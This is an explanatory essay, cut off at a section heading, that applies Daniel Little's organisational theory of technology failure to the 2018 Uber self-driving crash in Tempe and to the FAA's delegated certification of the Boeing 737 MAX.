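# Daniel Little on autonomous vehicles and the governance of autonomous systems

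## Little's account of why complex technologies fail

Daniel Little (born 1949) is an American philosopher of social science, professor emeritus at the University of Michigan-Dearborn and its chancellor for eighteen years. Since at least 2008 he has written on his blog, Understanding Society, about technological failures such as chemical plant explosions and spacecraft accidents. He holds that large failures of technology usually have causes in the organisations that build, run and regulate it, as well as in the machinery. In most of this work, he argues against ending an inquiry with the person nearest the accident. Self-driving cars also raise the question of where the causes of a failure lie. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle without continuous human control. A company testing one may put a safety driver in the car to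 watch the road and take over when the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) noted that the safety driver faced possible criminal charges after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

In *Philosophy and the study of technology failure*, posted on the blog in September 2018, Little asked what a philosopher could add to a subject already studied by engineers, organisational specialists and policy experts. He answered that accidents are complicated, but outsiders can follow them more easily than quantum mechanics. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each kind of cause, and someone with no allegiance to engineering or management theory may be well placed to do that. Philosophers also have long experience with questions of fault. Little did not expect to do much original empirical research, and nearly all the evidence in his posts comes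 from other people's case studies, which he reads, compares and sorts.

Little's central claim, made in *System safety* the same month, is that people explaining an accident tend to look first for someone who made a mistake, and so miss causes in management, supervision and the flow of information. One of his examples is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's analysis of the 1984 release of toxic gas from the Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. Gauges were out of service, alarms were defective, and there were too few oxygen masks. Managers had responded poorly to earlier safety audits, and cost-cutting had reduced maintenance and staff. The official Indian investigation, Little writes, ignored all of this. Leveson concluded that the maintenance worker at the centre of the story hardly mattered, because a long series of decisions had left the plant in a state where any slight error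 could cause a disaster. An investigator who stops at the worker may have found a real cause, but the conditions that made the error so dangerous remain.

Little holds that organisations can cause failures, though some social scientists would reply that only people act. In *Organizational failure as a meso cause* (2012), he points out that we readily accept statements such as "divided command makes an army respond badly to attack". In a paper from the same year, summarised on the blog, he argues that "organisational deficiencies caused Bhopal" can stand as an explanation without being traced through each employee, because we know in general how organisations work through the people in them. That seems right, but it also lets an investigator name an organisational cause without showing how it affected the valve or the gauge.

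### Perrow, Vaughan, Hopkins and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He singled out two properties of dangerous systems, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone has time to diagnose it. Little gives the example of a reactor in which a pump fails, a valve sticks shut, and in under a minute the fuel is hot enough to boil away its coolant. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) summarise how a small local fault at Three Mile Island combined with operators' misunderstanding of the plant and grew into a crisis that nearly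 released a disastrous amount of radiation. This was a system accident, meaning that several parts interacted to produce it and no single failure would have been enough. Perrow thought such accidents inevitable where both properties are present, and that backup devices often make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact. Little adopts this analysis but is less sure of its pessimism. In *High reliability organizations* (2019), he treats it as an open question whether better-run organisations can avoid such accidents.

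Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, explains how an organisation can carry on despite repeated warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan found in the archives that managers had followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find that they had broken the rules. After each flight, the engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the seals and fixed it. As the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger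 Launch Decision* (1996). In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing, and the investigating board, on which Vaughan sat, reached findings much like hers.

Little finds a more hopeful example in Vaughan's later study of air traffic control. He writes in *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023) that controllers learn through long practice to read the sky in ways that no manual describes. He shares Vaughan's view that cutting the number of controllers to save money makes collisions more likely. Little is reluctant to blame operators, and he has a high regard for what skilled operators do.

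Little follows Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, in tracing causes upward from the control room to the company and then to the state. The main case is the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, near Melbourne, on 25 September 1998, which killed two men and cut off the state of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks. Hopkins (2003) sets out the sequence in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*. Operators mishandled a bypass valve, and the resulting overflow eventually stopped the pumps that circulated warm oil. A metal heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. When the operators restarted the warm oil, the exchanger cracked and the escaping gas caught fire.

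Esso blamed its operators for the whole accident. Hopkins found that the company had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne in 1992 to cut costs, so nobody on site could warn against restarting the oil flow. It had also saved money by putting off a HAZOP of that plant, a study in which engineers systematically imagine everything that might go wrong. Esso measured safety by the number of injuries that kept people off work, and had brought that number almost to zero. A month before the explosion, ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nobody entered this in the reporting system, which staff used for injuries. In his post on the case, *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), Little adds that Esso's parent company, Exxon, already knew from earlier incidents that extreme cold could make such equipment brittle. Hopkins also faults the Victorian government for not requiring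 a safety case at Longford, in which the operator must show the regulator how it has identified its hazards and how it will control them.

Little takes the engineering side of his account from Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. Her most telling example is the Mars Polar Lander. As it descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious electrical signals, as engineers had expected. The software registered these signals as a landing and switched off the engines, and the lander crashed. Every part had met its specification, so Leveson and colleagues conclude that reliability and safety are different properties, and that safety belongs to the whole system. Her method, called STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control. It starts from constraints that must never be violated. At Bhopal, one such constraint was that water must not touch the chemical in the tanks. The analyst then asks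 who or what enforces each constraint, from the valve up to the regulator, and what information they get about whether it still holds.

Little distinguishes organisational problems from system safety in the narrow, technical sense, whereas Leveson treats them together. For example, a nuclear plant can train and supervise its workers to keep two vessels of radioactive solution from getting too close to each other, or it can design vessels whose shape prevents this. Little calls the need for training and supervision an organisational problem and the shape of the vessels a matter of system safety.

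### The four groups of causes

In *Sources of technology failure* (May 2023), Little sorted the causes he had collected into four groups. System failures come from the technology itself, including its original design. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, the instrument on one tower measured the depth of flammable liquid only up to ten feet. Above that there was an alarm, which staff routinely ignored, and the operators could not tell that the liquid had passed eighty feet and was about to reach the top. Many old plants never had an overall design. Their owners added and altered equipment for decades, until nobody understood the whole plant.

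Organisational dysfunctions are the largest group of causes. Little's example is Deepwater Horizon, the rig in the Gulf of Mexico that had a blowout in 2010. These dysfunctions include warnings that one unit fails to pass to another, managers who do not know enough to recognise a dangerous alarm, and poor oversight of subcontractors. Relentless cost-cutting and a weak safety culture recur in a great many of the case studies. Safety culture means the habits, priorities and procedures by which an organisation notices hazards and acts on them. Executives say that safety comes first but measure it by days lost to injury, as Esso did.

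Behavioural shortcomings are lapses by particular people, and Little's examples are Bhopal and, again, Texas City. A tired supervisor might forget to brief the next shift, or an inspector might give in to pressure and overlook a "minor" deviation. His examples of regulatory failure are Longford, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the 2023 train derailment at East Palestine, also in Ohio. The causes of such failures include a lack of money or enforcement powers, and regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Little adds delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff check that its product meets safety rules. He thinks the Boeing 737 MAX showed that this practice is open to distortion.

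Little acknowledges that the groups overlap and that major disasters often involve most or all of them. His placement of Bhopal is still odd, because in 2018 he cited with approval Leveson's finding that the worker's error was close to irrelevant, yet five years later he used the accident as an example of individual behaviour. Perhaps he means that bad management shows itself in what tired or hurried people do, but then behaviour is hardly a separate kind of cause. He also gives no rule for deciding which group matters most in a given accident, although he had assigned that job to the philosopher.

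### Whether the account explains too easily

The list includes so many causes that an investigator can find some of them after any accident. Firms that have never had a disaster also cut costs and lose messages between departments. Little's early post on Challenger, *Explaining technology failure* (2008), shows how easily the thesis can be confirmed. He sets Vaughan's work beside two other diagnoses. Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed poor scientific communication, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly blamed excessive deference to those who decided on the launch. Little remarks that either way, the cause lay in NASA's decision-making. But the two diagnoses call for different fixes, and an account that either would confirm doesn't help in choosing between them.

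Hopkins counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it, and he accepts that this test allows an unlimited number of causes. At the public inquiry into Longford, the parties chose the causes that suited their interests. Esso pointed to its operators, the insurers to Esso's negligence, and the trade unions to the regulations they hoped to change. Hopkins defends his approach on practical grounds. He reasons that if every link was necessary, breaking any one would probably have prevented the explosion, so complexity makes accidents easier to prevent. Leveson and colleagues argue, however, that organisations drift towards danger, and that once one has drifted far enough, some other event would have set off the loss if the actual trigger had not. If so, correcting the valve error at Longford might only have delayed an accident, and Hopkins's diagram does not show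 which links are worth the most effort.

Perrow's theory is much easier to test against the accident record than Little's claim that failures "usually" have an organisational side, because Perrow ranked whole industries by complexity and coupling. He admitted a "possible circularity", since he might have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents, and he said that a proper test would need new cases and stricter concepts. Leveson and colleagues compared his ranking with the record and found a poor match. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft at the dangerous end, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and airliners crash very rarely. Mining and oil refining, which he rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have bad records. They attributed the mismatch to vague definitions and to comparing industries with quite different hazards.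 Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, where he finds that the theory covers very few accidents and is of little use for policy.

Little's evidence is also limited, because almost all of his cases are disasters. Without similar plants that had the same faults and did not explode, nobody can say how much any one fault raises the risk. Leveson and colleagues make the reverse criticism of a rival school, the theorists of "high reliability organisations", who they say studied organisations with long safe records and assumed that whatever these did had kept them safe.

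Leveson proposes doing the analysis beforehand. In her procedure, STPA, engineers list the ways control could become inadequate and then work out how each might come about. Her group also modelled NASA's programme for returning to the Moon. In the model, pushing to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2% and badly damaged safety, while early attention to safety helped both schedule and budget. These are real predictions about whether risk will rise or fall, but they come from simulation, and the evidence Leveson and colleagues offer for their value is that managers found them surprising and persuasive.

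Little replies that one can judge an organisation before it fails. In *High reliability organizations* he takes five maxims from the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe: notice weak signals, avoid simplification, stay close to operations, build resilience and defer to expertise. He writes that a firm that discourages its middle managers from reporting worries is already in "a pre-catastrophe situation". This implies that, of two similar plants, the one that has sent its engineers away and stopped hearing bad news should have more accidents. To test that, someone would have to score a number of plants and then wait to see which had more accidents, but Little offers no scale for the scoring. In *Accident analysis and systems thinking* he suggests using Bayesian statistics to combine known failure rates, such as those of pumps, with expert estimates of, for example, how far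 timetable pressure makes a train driver less attentive. This would give a testable estimate, but he does not calculate one.

Little came closest to looking ahead in *System safety engineering*, a 2014 post on Leveson in which he discussed self-driving cars. Each car has its own control system, but an expressway carrying hundreds of them, perhaps with human drivers mixed in, is another system that can fail in its own ways. Little asked how the cars would respond to a jack-knifed truck across all three lanes. He thought it more disciplined to search first for the paths to an accident, using STAMP and STPA, than to put some vehicles on the road and see how they interact, an approach Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly". He left that analysis to the engineers, and ended by asking what would happen if one disabling bump at an intersection led to half a dozen more, and then to a gigantic pile-up.

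## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and who was responsible

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The crash happened on a city street and involved no other vehicle, unlike the crowded expressway Little had worried about in 2014.

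Little does not appear to have posted about the crash. He published *System safety* on Understanding Society six months later, when only a preliminary official report on the crash existed. The post warns against looking first for the person who made a mistake, but it does not mention Uber or self-driving cars. His 2023 list of accidents also omits the crash. Applying his ideas to Tempe therefore means inferring from his other work, and he might judge the case differently.

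### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report in November 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash largely from the car's data. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along a traffic lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again.

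| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
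| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

Without a history of positions, the software could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted a path parallel to the car, like that of a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although if that classification had held, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

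Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

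The car had ample distance to stop. At 43 mph, or about 19 metres a second, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds, which agrees with the NTSB's figure of 350 feet. Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake on that road at 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so from 44 mph the car needed about 21 metres. When the software finally registered an emergency, about 22 metres remained. Full braking might just have been enough, though real brakes take a moment to build up force. Even without the pause, Uber's settings ruled out stopping in time, because they capped braking at 0.71 g and made it build up gradually, so the car would have needed about 40 metres.

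The final report corrects several details from the preliminary one that still circulate. The University of York (2019) repeated the early figures, which put first detection at about six seconds before impact and the decision that the car must act at 1.3 seconds. Press accounts quoted in downes.ca's *First Law of Robotics* said the software first classified Herzberg as an unknown object, but the radar had first registered a vehicle. They also said the system could not alert the driver, whereas the final report records an alert that came too late to help. According to the same accounts, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking "to reduce potential for erratic vehicle behavior", but the final report gives other reasons.

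Volvo's safety system came with the car and could warn of a collision, detect pedestrians and brake by itself. It switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Both companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain is better evidence. A standard car of the same model, driven at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

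Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo system switched on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's commands would take priority. The two systems had been incompatible, but the companies fixed this within nine months once the crash gave them a reason to.

### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez's account, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving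 at 5 mph and knew someone would be there.

The NTSB allows that an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet from the point of impact. It calculates that the driver then had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. That figure looks too low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the two seconds of braking from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would at full speed. Calculated from distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to begin braking.

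Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Footage from the camera facing her shows her looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same part of Mill Avenue during an earlier lap. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers claimed, according to Fox News, that she was looking at an Uber staff messaging app while the show played. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the video doesn't show which screen she was watching. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log conflicts with this. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but her work was part of the reason.

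Uber had designed the driver's job as well as the car. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018), treated the vehicle and driver as Uber's "testing system". Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and using one person per car let the company run more cars. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if her attention wandered.

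People are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in aviation crashes, air traffic control and laboratory simulations. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Every car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked on her, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Company policy called for dismissal, but nine received more training instead. Vasquez had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

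Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also acted as safety manager. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the division knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained drivers for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. The software still made no provision for these pedestrians, so the company relied on the driver to deal with a hazard it expected.

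There had been warnings before the crash. Fortune (2018) reported that when Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco, the company first blamed a safety driver, but evidence later emerged that the automated system was at fault. Documents leaked in 2017 showed that Uber's drivers had to take over far more often than its rivals' drivers did. This made attentive drivers more important, yet within months Uber cut the number in each car from two to one.

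### The crash in Little's four groups

The NTSB's findings fit Little's four groups of causes fairly well, though this sorting is an inference, not Little's own. The discarded positions and limited braking were system failures. The missing safety department, unwatched recordings and loss of the second employee were organisational failures, and Vasquez's distraction was behavioural. The regulatory failures were at the state and federal levels.

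Arizona had allowed testing since 2015 without requiring companies to apply. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to file one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. Federal rules did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber did not break them by disabling Volvo's system. It is harder to show that better regulation would have saved Herzberg than that automatic braking would have. A reviewer might have objected to relying on one distracted operator as the last safeguard, or might have accepted a plan that described the operator as attentive.

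Some findings could go in more than one group. Disabling the Volvo system was partly a technical decision, because the radars clashed, and partly an organisational one, because Uber started testing before resolving the clash. Other findings fit none of the groups. The NTSB lists Herzberg's conduct as a contributing factor. She crossed outside a crosswalk in front of an approaching car, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment. The central reservation also had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Little's behavioural group covers people who work in or inspect an organisation, so it has no obvious place for a pedestrian.

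The system reported no faults during the trip, and the software followed its design. In this respect the Tempe crash resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander more than the accident at Three Mile Island. Leveson's method fits the case better than a search for broken parts. One safety constraint was that the car must not hit a person in the road. The software was supposed to enforce this constraint but relied on the driver in an emergency, and the managers who were supposed to make sure she was watching rarely checked.

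In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Carl Macrae reanalysed the crash and divided the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic domain, which concerns knowledge, has no direct counterpart among Little's groups, and Tempe shows why it may deserve one. The software tracked something ahead for more than five seconds without alerting the driver. Uber held recordings of drivers looking away from the road, and Arizona had no process for learning of either problem. In each case information failed to reach someone who could have acted on it, but Little's scheme would put the three failures under separate groups: the system, the organisation and regulation. His list does give regulators their own group, which Macrae's five domains do not.

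### Probable cause and criminal blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The statement of causes does not mention NHTSA, although the NTSB criticises the agency at length elsewhere and addressed recommendations to it.

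This ranking fits poorly with the NTSB's own analysis. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green approves of the NTSB's attention to the inevitable loss of vigilance on a route Vasquez had driven so often, and finds it inexplicable that the NTSB then makes her the probable cause and Uber only a contributor. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the driver's mind. He is right that the ranking needs an argument, but he excuses Vasquez too readily if he attributes everything to lost vigilance. Anyone's attention may drift after an hour of watching a car drive itself, but her phone was already streaming the show a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and company rules forbade using a phone at the wheel.

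The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and the legal outcome was more lopsided than its findings. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and by March 2019 prosecutors had decided that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide from September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could later reduce to a misdemeanour.

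The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in the safety driver's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and a driver doing that would have had at least two seconds to respond.

Elish describes the way blame falls on the nearest person as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The criminal cases fit this closely, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. The analogy works less well as a defence of Vasquez, because it concerns people with little control over an automated system,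 and she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. However, she did not control how many people were in the car, what the software did in an emergency or whether anyone checked on her.

Little's position allows for both individual and corporate blame. In *Philosophy and the study of technology failure*, on Understanding Society, he wrote that accidents sometimes involve "culpable behavior by individuals and corporations". On his account, Vasquez could be at fault and Uber would still have had a part in the crash.

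The strongest evidence against an organisational reading is that Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching. The NTSB concluded this, and the distances support it. But under Hopkins's test, every necessary condition is a cause, and Vasquez's inattention was only one of several. Herzberg would probably also have lived if the Volvo system had been on. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself and wrote the software knowing what had gone wrong, but the result shows that the engineering of the time could have prevented the failure.

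Uber could have changed more beforehand than Vasquez could. She could have put away her phone, but Uber chose the software, staffing and supervision for its whole fleet, and it already knew that other drivers were using phones. Replacing Vasquez with another driver would therefore probably have left much of the danger in place. Nobody can say how much, because Uber kept no record of how many recordings its managers had checked to find those 18 drivers, so the rate of phone use is unknown. A high rate would strongly support an organisational explanation of the crash, while a very low one would make Vasquez look more like an exception.

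Uber's changes after the crash addressed the conditions as well as the driver. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a safety department separate from the teams developing the software. It also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, at which the same Volvo braking at the same rate needs about 7 metres to stop.

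## The Boeing 737 MAX and the failure of delegated regulation

Uber did not need anyone's approval to test its cars in Arizona, but an American airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and by 10 March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Little wrote three posts about the MAX that year. He blamed Boeing's management, and he blamed the FAA for leaving so much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

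The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, it draws heavily on Boeing and FAA records, and other official reviews also found that the FAA knew too little about the software at the centre of both crashes.

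### How MCAS worked

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The old engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, engine thrust could now tip the nose up further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack as the pilot pulled it, although the rules require smooth resistance. To correct these problems, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

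MCAS read the angle of attack from one of two sensors and did not check it against the other. If the reading was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. When they trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset, and it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

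Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classed a failure of MCAS as less than "hazardous". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots. In March 2016 managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser further at low speed, and Boeing did not reanalyse the effects of a failure. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

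On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia replaced a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor gave a false reading on the next flight, and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two switches. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the switches. The next day MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing sent airlines an explanation of MCAS on 10 November. Four months later another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

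FlightGlobal reported that Boeing at first insisted pilots could have disabled MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The procedure worked on the 28 October flight, but it was the third pilot who thought of it. The MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but that alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it.

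### Little's diagnosis of Boeing

Little published his analysis of Boeing, *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, on Understanding Society in May 2019. He called the analysis preliminary because he relied on press reports. In his account, engineers and software experts lacked authority, safety oversight was weak, executives had divided incentives, and management controls broke down, which led to faulty manufacturing. Above all, he thought Boeing had put cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgement.

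Later evidence supports Little most strongly on cost and speed. Managers kept a clock in their conference room counting down to the programme's milestones. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests on the aircraft's electronics. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing employees recorded in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system.

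The evidence on executives' incentives is weaker. Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. But the award does not show that he would have decided differently about MCAS without it.

Little's picture of managers overriding engineers is only partly right. In 2013, management did reject an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator because of its cost and the training it might require. But when a Boeing employee raised concerns in 2016 about false sensor readings and repeated activation, colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he relied on the engineers' advice, though none of them reported to him. Weak safety oversight, which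 Little also lists, explains this better than engineers' lack of authority does.

Little was wrong to write that faults in the sensor had persisted through the design process. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a second-hand part that a Florida repair firm had rebuilt. The design fault was that MCAS depended on a single sensor. A supervisor at the 737 factory warned in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality, but the committee attributes the crashes to the aircraft's design, false assumptions about pilots, and poor management and oversight.

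### The FAA's reliance on Boeing

Little had already written about the regulator in March 2019, in a post on Understanding Society called *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters*. Under delegated certification, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf. Little saw an inherent conflict of interest, because their careers depend on the company whose designs they judge. He cited a 2015 article in which Perrow, the theorist of normal accidents, complained that firms can choose their own inspectors. A chemical company, for example, might pick local police or firefighters, who know how much economic power it has in the area. Little thought the certification of the MAX had the same defect.

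The comparison is a good one. The FAA introduced its current form of delegation in 2005, and the transport department's inspector general later found that this had greatly reduced the agency's role in approving the representatives who did the delegated work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure". An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also found such pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

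Yet one representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and at least four knew about the test pilot's ten-second response. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In May, Little added that the FAA lacked the expertise to detect design failures and deferred to Boeing. The international panel agreed that the FAA lacked expertise. According to Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, two FAA employees who were relatively unfamiliar with the underlying systems reviewed Boeing's analysis of MCAS. Boeing protests that it repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and described it as new. The panel explained that the information reached separate groups in fragments. It believed that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a further study, which would probably have shown that the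 stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces pilots move with the control column.

Little's third post, *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, appeared on Understanding Society in October 2019 and concerns a 2018 law that Boeing and its trade associations had lobbied for. The law required the FAA to hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the outset, and barred it from taking that responsibility back unless an investigation or inspection justified doing so. It also set up an industry-centred group to oversee the agency's performance and advise on its employees' pay. A former FAA lawyer told the *New York Times* that the law "mandated regulatory capture", and Little called the newspaper's report a "smoking gun".

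As Little acknowledges, the FAA certified the MAX under the older rules, so the law cannot have contributed to the crashes. Better evidence of capture comes from cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. With MCAS, the specialists never had enough information to object, and a more independent FAA with the same information would still have certified the aircraft.

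### The case for delegation

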